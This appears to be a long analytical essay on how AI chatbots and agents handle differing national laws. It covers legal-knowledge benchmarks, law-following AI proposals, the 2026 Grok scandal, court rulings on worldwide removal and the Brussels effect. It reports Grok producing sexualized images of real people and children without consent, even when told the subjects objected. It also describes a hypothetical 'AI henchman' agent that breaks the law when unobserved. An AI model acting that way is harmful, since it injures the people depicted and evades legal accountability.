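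A second bilingual coder relabeled 150 of the answers without seeing the original labels and agreed on 83.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, a level researchers usually consider substantial. This agreement is good enough for differences this large, although the other 2,370 labels depend on one person's judgment.

The prompts are a bigger limitation because a real question about overtime pay would often contain clues to the country, such as a currency or city name, and the user could answer a follow-up question. Wang and Suresh also can't separate the effect of language from the effects of translated wording or hidden instructions that companies may add. They tested only two languages and didn't study whether users notice when an answer describes the wrong country's rules.

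The audit measures which country's law an answer describes. A developer also has to know which country's law governs what its model may say, and the two can differ. If a man in Toronto asks about inheritance rules in Shanghai, a good answer describes Chinese law, but Canadian law governs what the chatbot may tell him. The location signals that developers use to vary behavior by country would help show that Canadian law applies to the chatbot, but could also lead the model to describe Canadian inheritance law when he asked about China's.

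### When the model acts

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as buying things or sending messages, as well as writing answers. When a model's answer describes the wrong country's law, the user can still check it before doing anything. An agent that applies the wrong law may act before anyone checks, and its actions can affect people who never used it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents therefore threaten a wider range of legally protected interests than systems that only produce content. People are using agents anyway, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this contradicts an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe.

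In an invented example, a French citizen who runs a tutoring business in Canada asks an agent to buy a list of private tutors' contact details and send each tutor a job offer. An American company developed the agent, which runs on a server in Japan. The agent buys the list from a website in Singapore. One of the tutors lives in Germany and never agreed to be on the list.

| Country | Basis for applying its law | What its law might cover |
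|---|---|---|
| Canada | Territory: the user gave the instruction there | How her business recruits and sends messages |
| United States | Territory: the developer operates there. Parties' choice: its terms of service name California law | What the developer owes the user |
| Japan | Territory: the server processed the data there | How the operator handles data on the server |
| Singapore | Territory: the seller operates there. Parties' choice: the website's terms name Singapore law | The sale of the list |
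| Germany | Effects: the tutor received the message there | The use of her personal data |
| France | Nationality: the user is a French citizen | Crimes that France punishes even when its citizens commit them abroad |

More than one of these laws can apply at once. In a private dispute, such as a complaint that the list was out of date, a court picks one country's law for each issue, which lawyers call choice of law. Which court hears the case is a separate question, so a Canadian court could hear the user's complaint and decide it under Singapore law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats this as a distinction an AI system must be able to make before it can handle a cross-border case.

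Each legislature decides how far its criminal laws and regulations reach. The EU AI Act, for instance, covers systems placed on the EU market wherever the provider is located, as *Governance by Design* (2026) notes. A developer could therefore comply with the law named in its contract and still break several others.

### Turning legal principles into instructions

Territory is the easiest principle to turn into an instruction, because the model only has to follow the law of the place where the act happens. In a conversation, that usually means the user's location. But the purchase of the list was spread across Canada, Japan and Singapore. A developer could tell the agent to follow the law of only one of these places, but the server's location would be a poor choice because the company can move its processing to another country without the user noticing.

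Under the effects principle, a state applies its law to conduct abroad that causes harm at home, as the United States did in the *Hartford Fire* antitrust case. A developer could tell an agent to find out whom an action will affect and where those people are before it contacts them or uses their data, though sometimes the agent won't be able to. The principle also needs a limit, because a public post can affect readers in every country.

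Instructions based on nationality would work poorly for most purposes. A model rarely knows a user's citizenship, and asking for it is intrusive. Such instructions could also lead to discrimination, given that Llama 3.1 refused nearly all the North Korean prompts in the test described earlier.

When a contract names the law that governs it, an agent can easily read the terms and apply that law. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The tutor in Germany never agreed to the website's terms, so they can't take away her rights. Many countries also let consumers keep some of their home law's protections whatever the contract says.

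Kolt and colleagues ask who has the authority to choose the jurisdiction: legislators, courts, developers or users. Until a legislature or court decides, any instruction a developer writes is only the developer's guess about which law applies.

### Which laws should an agent obey?

An agent would have fewer conflicts to resolve if it had to obey only the most important laws. O'Keefe and colleagues propose something close to this. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it.

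They give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the rules on compensating people for harm), and don't argue that agents must obey every law. It matters far more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. They would also let agents take some legal risk, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law applies.

A short list of core laws helps across borders where countries agree. Fraud and theft are crimes almost everywhere, so an agent can refuse to commit them without knowing where the people involved are. The list helps less with constitutional law, because the agent still has to know which constitution applies. Countries also differ widely on privacy, speech and consumer protection, and much of that law is outside the core that O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize.

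Where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own reading. They worry that an agent relying on its own reading might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. When predicting a ruling, the agent would have to ignore improper influences on the outcome, such as the chance to bribe a judge or hide evidence. Predicting rulings wouldn't work well for rules that bind a government but rarely come before a court.

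US federal courts already make similar predictions. When they have to apply a state's law and the state's courts haven't settled the point, they estimate how its highest court would rule. An agent could do the same for a foreign court, but it would first need to know which country's court to consider. O'Keefe and colleagues end with ten questions for further research, none of which is about how an agent should choose the country.

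The gap matters because the proposal borrows from the law on human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, traces the proposal to the doctrine that agents keep an independent duty to obey the law while working for someone else. An employee works in a particular place and has a nationality, so it is usually clear which laws she must obey. An AI agent has no nationality and may run on servers in several countries.

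When O'Keefe first proposed law-following AI online, in *Law-Following AI 1*, a commenter objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant that AI should follow all laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. The commenter's argument is weaker for laws that vary by country, because even an AI that followed human preferences perfectly would need to know how long a landlord in a given place has to return a deposit.

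O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection is that their requirements could slow governments' adoption of AI, though they expect good design can deal with this. They also worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behavior of every law-following agent at once, and suggest having randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes first. An agent that served many countries would need some way to limit a ruling to the country whose court made it. O'Keefe and colleagues, like Kolt and colleagues, appeal to the legitimacy of democratically enacted law, but this does little to justify obeying an unelected government's ban.

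More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their ideas but is not meant as a consensus statement.

### How well do models know each country's law?

Leading models now do very well on short legal questions that name the jurisdiction. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested them on 55 legal issues, using the same facts under the law of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. When the question named one jurisdiction, four leading models chose the right conclusion at least 97.8% of the time.

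The models did worse when they had to match each country to a conclusion from a list. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all three countries correctly in 86.9% of cases, Qwen3.7-Max in 71.8%, GPT-5.6 in 43.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can have learned the rules and still assign them to the wrong country.

Both sets of results need some caution. Yang and colleagues kept only questions for which three earlier models gave the same answer and cited acceptable sources. This probably removed many hard questions and raised the scores for questions that named a country.

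The lowest matching scores may also reflect a problem with the answer format. When GPT-5.6 failed, it usually got all three countries wrong, whereas a model that only swapped two countries' rules would still get the third right. Llama 3.3, a much older model, matched California correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 46.6% for GPT-5.6. A format problem would explain these results better than ignorance of the law, so Claude's score is probably a better guide to what current models can do.

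The models were much less reliable at citing the law behind their answers. On questions that named a country, GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 for how well its citations matched the correct ones. Giving models retrieved legal texts only slightly improved their combined score for answers and citations. A developer's lawyers would therefore find even a correct answer hard to check.

Accuracy also depends on the place. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal problems from an online forum, asking them to identify and summarize a relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers checked the summaries against the actual laws and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, counting minor errors such as citing the wrong subsection. The rate of serious errors ranged from 24% for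 Los Angeles to 46% for Sydney.

All 32 answers that cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error, compared with 39% of answers that cited Australia's national employment law. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about a law when fewer websites discuss it, which would make small countries with less widely used languages the hardest cases.

Current models would make far fewer errors. They would also greatly improve on the older results in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), where Llama and Gemini models often scored below 50% on legal tests such as *LEXam* (2025), a collection of Swiss, European and international law exam questions. But the gap between large and small jurisdictions may persist if it comes from how much people have written about each one.

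These tests mostly skip the step of working out which country matters. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing it, with 60 invented cases about which courts in the EU could hear a cross-border dispute. With a basic prompt, 40.6% of a model's answers met all the requirements, including the right conclusion and the right legal provisions. Adding relevant legal texts raised this to 53.3%, and requiring a strict answer format raised it to 56.1%. When software also checked each answer against written rules and gave the model one chance to correct it, the figure rose to 79.4%.

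Ma and colleagues developed their legal library on the same cases they used to test it, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. An expert found that one answer passed the automatic checks but could confuse a country's courts with those of a particular city. The cases concern which court may hear a dispute, so they don't show whether the model could choose the applicable law.

Researchers have tested agents even less. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) checks whether agents break EU law when they carry out harmless-looking requests, but it doesn't cover other legal systems or tasks with several steps. A test of a task like the purchase of the tutors' list would have to cover both.

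### Three ways to choose the law

A developer could let the model reason about the law itself. This is the most flexible design, since the model can search for current statutes and handle situations nobody planned for, but it is also the hardest to check. The model may know little about a small country's law, and two users with the same problem may get different treatment. Curran and colleagues found that answers a model gave consistently over ten attempts were much less likely to contain errors, so a developer could have the model stop when its answers vary. This wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

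Alternatively, the provider could maintain a table of rules for each country and give the model the relevant entries. Kolt and colleagues suggest putting rules in the system message and letting the model consult regularly updated legal databases while it works. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes such a system for banks, which defines common goals for all countries and translates each into the terms of, for example, EU, US, British and Singaporean rules. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds a register of conflicts between countries' rules and a process for keeping up with new laws.

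With a table, the provider's lawyers can read and correct each rule, and every user in a country gets the same treatment. A table suits a clear rule such as the ban on describing the Lantern Party. But it goes out of date whenever a law changes and can't cover every subject in every country. The software still has to decide which country's entry to use, so in the tutoring example it would need to know that one tutor lives in Germany. Someone also has to decide what to do when two entries conflict. Even among Canadian rules, *SCITUS* found conflicts that have no technical solution and need a decision by the organization's managers.

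In the third design, the model asks the user which country they mean. Wang and Suresh recommend this for questions about taxes, benefits and similar subjects when the user hasn't named a place. If the model has to answer first, it should begin by saying which country's rules it has assumed. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

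Asking the user which country's law applies works well when the user knows the answer and has no reason to hide it. A person with a tax question wants the right country's rules, but a person who wants a description of the Lantern Party can name another country to get it. The tutoring business's owner probably doesn't know where each tutor lives, and she can't waive a stranger's rights. An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask.

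The best design therefore depends on whose interests the law protects. If the user only wants information about a law, the model should ask which country she means. If the law restricts what the developer may provide, a maintained table is safer than the user's word. An agent that affects other people needs both a table and enough reasoning ability to notice who those people are. In the tutoring example, the agent could look up the rules for each country it has identified and leave out any tutor whose country it can't determine, which would do the business little harm. If an action is hard to undo and the laws conflict, the agent should stop and leave the decision to a person.

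## Is it enough to block a behavior only where it is illegal?

The German tutor in the earlier example never used the agent that wrote to her. A woman whose photo a stranger uploads to an image generator is in the same position. The software affects her, but its developer has no record of her and doesn't know where she lives. Elon Musk's company xAI faced this problem in January 2026, when users of its chatbot Grok were making huge numbers of sexualized images of real people. The company blocked some of these images only for users in places where they were illegal.

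### The wave of images

Grok has an app, a website and a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned. When a user replied to someone's photo with "put her in a bikini", Grok would often post the altered picture publicly. A researcher had noticed Grok following similar requests in May 2025, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026).

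Such requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They used one AI model to identify which of 525,000 images showed women and another to judge which were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

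The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reached a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images posted over 11 days. It classified 65% as sexualized, which implies just over 3 million images. Its count included men and children, and it treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. As Conger and colleagues describe them, neither method checked whether the people were real or had consented. Both also left out images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website. The number of victims could therefore be well above or below what these estimates suggest.

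CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and from that estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put that estimate off by about a fifth in either direction. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all of these images child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet every country's legal definition because CCDH's count included images of children in swimwear.

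On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, although NPR found that free users could still make a few before X asked them to subscribe for $8 a month. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "insulting" to offer the same service for a fee.

AFP's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026) reported on January 15 that Indonesia had blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia had followed a day later, and the Philippines had become the third country to block it. Indonesia's government objected that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images of real Indonesian residents. The block could stop people in Indonesia from making such images, but it couldn't stop someone in Texas from making one of a woman in Jakarta, so the blocks were more useful as pressure on the company.

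### Two measures in one statement

On January 14, X announced two new restrictions. It would stop all users from having Grok's account edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

News reports sometimes merged the two measures. For example, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) began by applying the geographic limit to editing. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use* instead reported that the editing ban covered Grok's public account and applied worldwide. Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) quoted most of the statement, including which parts of the service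 each measure covered.

| Where the user makes the request | Editing a photo of a real person | Generating an image of a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Blocked for everyone | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok's chat inside X | Not mentioned | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok's own app and website | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The editing ban matters most to private individuals, because a model usually needs a photo to produce their likeness. A model may be able to draw a film star from her name alone, so the geographic block on generation probably matters more to famous people. X didn't explain whether "generate" also covered altering an uploaded photo in the chat.

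X also didn't publish its list of jurisdictions, although The Media Leader reported that the UK was on it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the company's own judgment about where the images were illegal. That judgment isn't simple, because a country may prohibit nude images but not bikini images, or prohibit sharing an image but not making it.

### Did the restrictions work?

Grok's public account began posting far fewer of these images. AI Forensics, a European research group, had found in early January that more than half of about 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. The group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that its measure for images on X had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. Much of that drop came before X's statement, so the limit to paying users or some unannounced safeguard probably caused it. After the statement, Conger and colleagues found that the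 account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Elsewhere the restrictions blocked much less. Kurtenbach reported that on January 15 free users could still edit images with a button on X and in Grok's app and website, and that a free account in California could generate images of people in bikinis. AI Forensics found that the app and website also produced full nudity and sexual acts.

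The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters in the United States and the UK gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts, a drop that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts.

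None of these results clearly shows whether the geographic block worked. The Independent doesn't separate the American results from the British ones, and a success in California might only mean that X considered the image legal there. The best evidence comes from CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*, which found on January 26 that the tool still worked for verified X users in the UK, the United States and the EU. If the UK was on X's list, either the block failed there or it didn't cover the way CBS made the request. A better test would be to send the same request through the same part of X from a country on the list and from one that isn't.

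Stopping new images also did not remove the old ones. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its direct web address. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit images.

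### The investigations so far

Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced the restrictions, before anyone had shown that the restrictions worked across the whole service. The larger investigations have moved slowly.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the case was still open on October 14 and had no provisional findings. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

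The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, writing on December 3, treats the case as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that X had classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the week she wrote, but she questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the existing ones.

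California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14 and two days later ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. His office later told Reuters that the investigation was "still very much underway".

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under state consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia argues X's January statements were misleading because users could still make sexualized images in Grok's app and on its website. The state wants $2,500 for each willful violation. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly to strengthen its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

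Virginia's argument depends partly on how consumers understood the announcement. X named only Grok's account and the chat inside X, so taken literally, the announcement promised nothing about the app. But someone who read that Grok could no longer undress people would hardly expect the company's other Grok products to keep doing it.

### Whose location matters?

Suppose a man in a country that permits these images uploads a photo of a British colleague, has Grok put her in a bikini, and posts the result on X. A block based on location would not stop him, even if it identified his country correctly, and her friends in London could see the picture. When X announced the block, The Media Leader pointed out that users in places that allow the images could still depict people who live where they are illegal.

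The user's location is a convenient test because the company can estimate it, despite the errors described earlier. But the company usually doesn't know where the woman in the photo is. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, pointed out in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that people can become victims without having an account on X or Grok. To apply the law of the victim's country, xAI would have to identify her from her face and look up where she lives, which would itself seriously invade her privacy.

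X's measure was a poor fit even for British law. Ofcom is investigating whether X protected people in the UK from seeing illegal images, wherever the images were made. Blocking British users from generating them leaves British viewers exposed to images made in other countries. To protect those viewers, X would have to detect the images when someone posts them and hide them in the UK.

That wouldn't fully protect the colleague either. If she has relatives in Canada or applies for a job in Singapore, people there could still see the picture. Ofcom (2026) stated when it opened its case that the Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

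Many other harms stay mostly in the user's country. If a country bans chatbots from recommending an unlicensed medicine, the law protects the user who might take it. A location-based block protects her unless she gets around it, and she isn't harmed if a patient in another country gets the recommendation. The ban on describing the Lantern Party is similar, whatever its merits, because no individual at home or abroad is injured when a foreigner reads about the party. A government might object that descriptions written abroad will reach its citizens, but every foreign newspaper creates the same problem.

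A developer can therefore start by identifying whom the law is meant to protect. If it is the user, her location is the right one to check. If it is someone else, the developer can tell very little from the user's location about whether that person is safe.

### How courts have treated worldwide orders

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than two decades, mostly in cases about removing existing content.

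In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block users in France from auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site, but didn't require it to remove the auctions for anyone else. Experts advising the court estimated that Yahoo could recognize about 70% of French users from their network addresses, so the court accepted a block it knew would be imperfect.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada went further and upheld an order for Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The company was accused of selling products based on Equustek's trade secrets. Most of its buyers were outside Canada, so removing the websites only from Canadian results would not have prevented most of the harm. The court added that Google could ask to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law. A US court later barred enforcement of the order in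 the United States, but a Canadian judge left it in place because American law didn't require Google to list the websites.

EU law gives people the right to have search engines remove certain links from results for their name. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that this law requires Google to remove the links for searches in the EU but not worldwide, partly because other countries balance privacy and public information differently. National authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing those interests.

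Nine days later, the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, about a post insulting an Austrian politician. It held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide, along with identical copies and some equivalent ones, as long as the order respects international law.

In 2024, X blocked users in Australia from seeing videos of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. Australia's online safety regulator wanted the videos hidden everywhere, because Australians could evade the block with a VPN. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order against X. It held that worldwide removal was not a reasonable step to require of X, since an Australian regulator would then be deciding what people in other countries could see. The regulator dropped the case the following month.

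The rulings fit a rough pattern. In the French and Australian cases, the law protected the public at home from seeing something, and the courts accepted a local block. Equustek and the Austrian politician were identifiable victims who could be harmed by what people saw abroad, and the courts allowed broader orders. *Google v. CNIL* fits less well, because a person seeking removal of a link is also an identifiable victim, but the court still left open the possibility of a worldwide order.

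### From removing a post to preventing an image

These rulings don't bind a developer choosing its own policy, and none of them concerned an AI model. Their reasoning applies only partly, because preventing an image from being made differs from removing one that already exists.

A removal order can identify the content exactly, so Facebook can search for copies of a particular post. The Court of Justice limited the duty to remove equivalent posts so that Facebook wouldn't have to make its own legal assessment of each one. An image generator has no existing post to compare with the request, so it has to determine whether the person is real, whether the clothing is revealing and whether the person consented. It will sometimes be wrong, and under a worldwide rule those mistakes affect users in every country. X's rule about clothing avoids the question of consent, but it stops a woman from editing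 her own holiday photo and lets someone else put her in a leotard against her wishes.

A local block also protects fewer people when it applies to generating content than when it applies to displaying it. When X hid the stabbing videos in Australia, it controlled what Australians saw on its site, although they could still look elsewhere. A block on generation controls only who can make an image. A user in another country can still make one and send it to people in the country with the block. *Google v. CNIL* is weak support for xAI's approach because Google had to restrict what people in the EU could find, not just what they could publish.

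A worldwide limit on generation, however, usually takes less from people abroad than a worldwide removal does. Removing a video everywhere deprives them of something that already exists and may be important news. If Grok refuses to undress a colleague in an image, nobody loses access to an existing work, and the user can still write about her or publish a genuine photo. The limit does block some lawful uses, such as satire of a politician or an advertisement whose model has agreed to appear. A general rule also blocks images before any court has found them unlawful, whereas Canada's order against Google came from a judge and concerned particular websites.

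The reasoning in *Equustek* about conflicting laws is the most applicable here. Laws that permit sexualized images of real people very rarely require a company to generate them, so xAI could have applied its strictest rule everywhere without creating a legal conflict.

### Respecting differences or protecting victims

The case for local blocks is strongest where countries reasonably disagree, because a local block lets each legislature decide for its own territory. One country may treat a cartoon of its king in swimwear as a crime, while its neighbor protects the cartoon as political satire. If the developer banned such cartoons everywhere, the monarchy would decide what its neighbor's citizens could draw. Applying the law of the place where the depicted person lives would have the same result, because the king lives in the country with the ban. Under that rule, an ordinary portrait of a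 woman with uncovered hair could be forbidden worldwide if she lived in a country that considers uncovered hair indecent.

Supporters of a worldwide block can reply that the woman in the altered photo didn't choose the laws of the user's country and can't vote to change them. If only her own country prohibits the image, her protection depends on where the user is. The user can also get around a block limited to certain countries by using a VPN or asking a friend abroad. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) argues for a common minimum standard across borders because legislatures and regulators are addressing the same harms in isolation. Negotiating one would take time, but a developer can adopt a minimum standard for its own model immediately.

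The argument for local variation has almost no force for sexualized images of children. Pfefferkorn told NPR that making such material is illegal "pretty much everywhere on Earth", so countries hardly disagree in ways a developer would need to respect. The case is nearly as clear for explicit images of adults who haven't consented. Laws differ on when making or sharing them is a crime, but few societies would defend a user's interest in creating a nude image of a colleague, and it harms her wherever he lives.

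Bikini images are harder, because many are harmless and some are satire. A worldwide rule about consent would be better than one about clothing. It could allow obvious satire of public figures, and let a user edit her own photo if the developer can reliably confirm that it is hers. Grok would still make mistakes, because a request usually doesn't show whether the person in the photo consents. But the Reuters reporters had told Grok outright that their subjects didn't consent, and a model can refuse such requests regardless of country.

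## When does one jurisdiction's rule become the worldwide default?

X applied one of its restrictions on Grok worldwide and the other only where the images were illegal. Any company that faces a strict rule in one market has these two options. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explained why companies often apply European Union rules worldwide. The EU regulates what companies sell in Europe, and some companies find it cheaper to sell the same thing everywhere. This doesn't require the EU to claim authority over people abroad, as a court does when it orders a worldwide removal.

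### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford gives five conditions in *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the same argument. Markets spread a rule only if all five hold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Bradford's example |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Companies can't afford to leave it | Japanese and Korean carmakers adapted to EU recycling rules; American ones, which sold almost no cars in the EU, mostly didn't |
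| Regulatory capacity | Officials need expertise and the power to punish companies | Many Asian economies are growing fast, but their regulators need time to catch up |
| A preference for strict rules | The strictest rule usually satisfies the laxer ones too | The United States led on consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s, and then the EU became stricter |
| Targets that can't move away | Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave | An EU tax on financial transactions could drive trading elsewhere |
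| Products that companies can't easily split by market | Otherwise they would follow the rule only in the EU | Dow makes all its chemicals to the EU standard, but film companies divide DVDs by region |

The first four conditions only ensure that foreign companies obey the rule in Europe. The fifth determines whether they also apply it elsewhere.

Sometimes the law makes splitting impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, the two American companies couldn't merge in the United States alone, although the US authorities had approved the deal. In other cases the obstacle is technical or economic. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for some markets and unmodified crops for others, but they would have to stop pollen drifting between fields and use separate equipment and storage. Some therefore grow only varieties that the EU has approved. In an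 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford said that reputation also matters, because some companies could split their products but don't want to tell customers elsewhere that they deserve less protection than Europeans.

A second set of model parameters for one country is expensive, but a country-specific system message costs very little. Bradford warned in 2014 that new technology might remove obstacles to this kind of separation. At the time, she thought Google had to follow EU privacy rules worldwide because it couldn't isolate its European data collection. By the time of *Google v. CNIL* in 2019, Google was removing links from European search results and leaving them in place elsewhere.

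Strictness alone doesn't make a speech rule spread. China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, but Bradford observed in 2021 that technology companies don't adopt the Chinese rules worldwide, because each company wants consumers to associate it with European values. Bradford also notes that when two countries are strict about different things and a company can't offer a different version of its product in each, it may follow a combined standard stricter than either country requires.

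Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect when companies voluntarily apply an EU rule outside the EU. In the de jure effect, other states copy the rule into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already meets the EU standard has a reason to lobby its own government to impose it on competitors that don't export. Governments also copy EU law because it is detailed and available in many languages, which helps countries with fewer specialist staff.

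A company that voluntarily extends an EU rule to users elsewhere can stop whenever its costs change. Those users usually have no legal right to complain unless their own parliament has copied the rule.

### The company's decision as an inequality

A company's choice depends on four amounts, each measured over a year:

- R is its revenue in the strict market, after ordinary running costs.
- F is what it costs to follow the rule there.
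- D is the cost of keeping two versions of the product.
- L is what the company would lose by applying the strict rule everywhere else, through lost sales, delays or extra work.

The company uses one version everywhere if D > L. It stays in the strict market only if R > F + min(D, L), meaning that its revenue there exceeds the full cost of compliance, including the cheaper of maintaining separate versions or using one version everywhere.

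Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in the EU and $2 billion elsewhere. Suppose also that one EU rule requires it to filter its training data and assess the model's risks before release, and another forbids its chatbot from giving personal medical advice.

| Millions of dollars a year | Training data and risk assessment | No personal medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| R: revenue in the EU | 500 | 500 |
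| F: cost of following the rule there | 30 | 20 |
| D: cost of two versions | 200 | 2 |
| L: loss from applying the rule elsewhere | 10 | 60 |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Two versions |
| Full cost of compliance | 40 | 22 |

To confine the first rule to Europe, the developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data and keep it up to date. Applying the rule everywhere only briefly delays launches in other countries, because the developer has already filtered the data and assessed the model.

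To comply with the medical rule, the developer needs only to add a system message for European users and do some testing. If it applied the rule everywhere, it would lose 3% of its revenue outside the EU, or $60 million, as users left for chatbots that still gave advice. It would therefore apply the rule only in Europe.

These results don't depend on the exact numbers. The developer would split the first product only if a second version cost less than $10 million. It would apply the medical rule worldwide only if the loss in other markets fell below $2 million, or 0.1% of its revenue from those markets.

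The second result can change if other countries copy the rule, because each one that does shrinks the market where the company could operate without it. If the other numbers stayed the same, countries accounting for about 97% of the developer's outside revenue would have to copy the medical rule before it was cheaper to apply it everywhere. A rule on answers is therefore more likely to spread through legislation than through companies' choices.

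The full cost of compliance can also make a company leave a market. If a smaller developer faced the same costs for the first rule but earned only $35 million in Europe, it would leave because it could afford the $30 million for Europe itself but not the total of $40 million.

The most important factor is how much of the product the company would have to build twice, and that doesn't always depend on whether the rule governs training or answers. A developer that can meet a training rule with a little post-training could confine the change to one variant quite cheaply. Conversely, a developer might enforce a speech rule by training its only model, and the restriction would then reach everyone who uses those parameters, as Chinese content rules do through some open-weight models. A rule on answers or the interface may also spread if nobody minds it. For a label saying that an answer comes from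 AI, L may be so close to zero that the company doesn't bother to find out where its users are.

### The predictions for AI and the EU's timetable

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft EU AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to have both a de facto and a de jure effect. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for large American technology companies with systems the Act classes as "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants. They also expected the Act to offer the first and most influential account of what trustworthy AI means in practice.

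The prediction about high-risk systems is still untested because the EU has postponed its rules for them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of June that the Council, which represents the member states, had approved the changes. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
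| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine providers of those models; the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
| December 2026 | The ban on AI tools for undressing people |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that already need safety approval |

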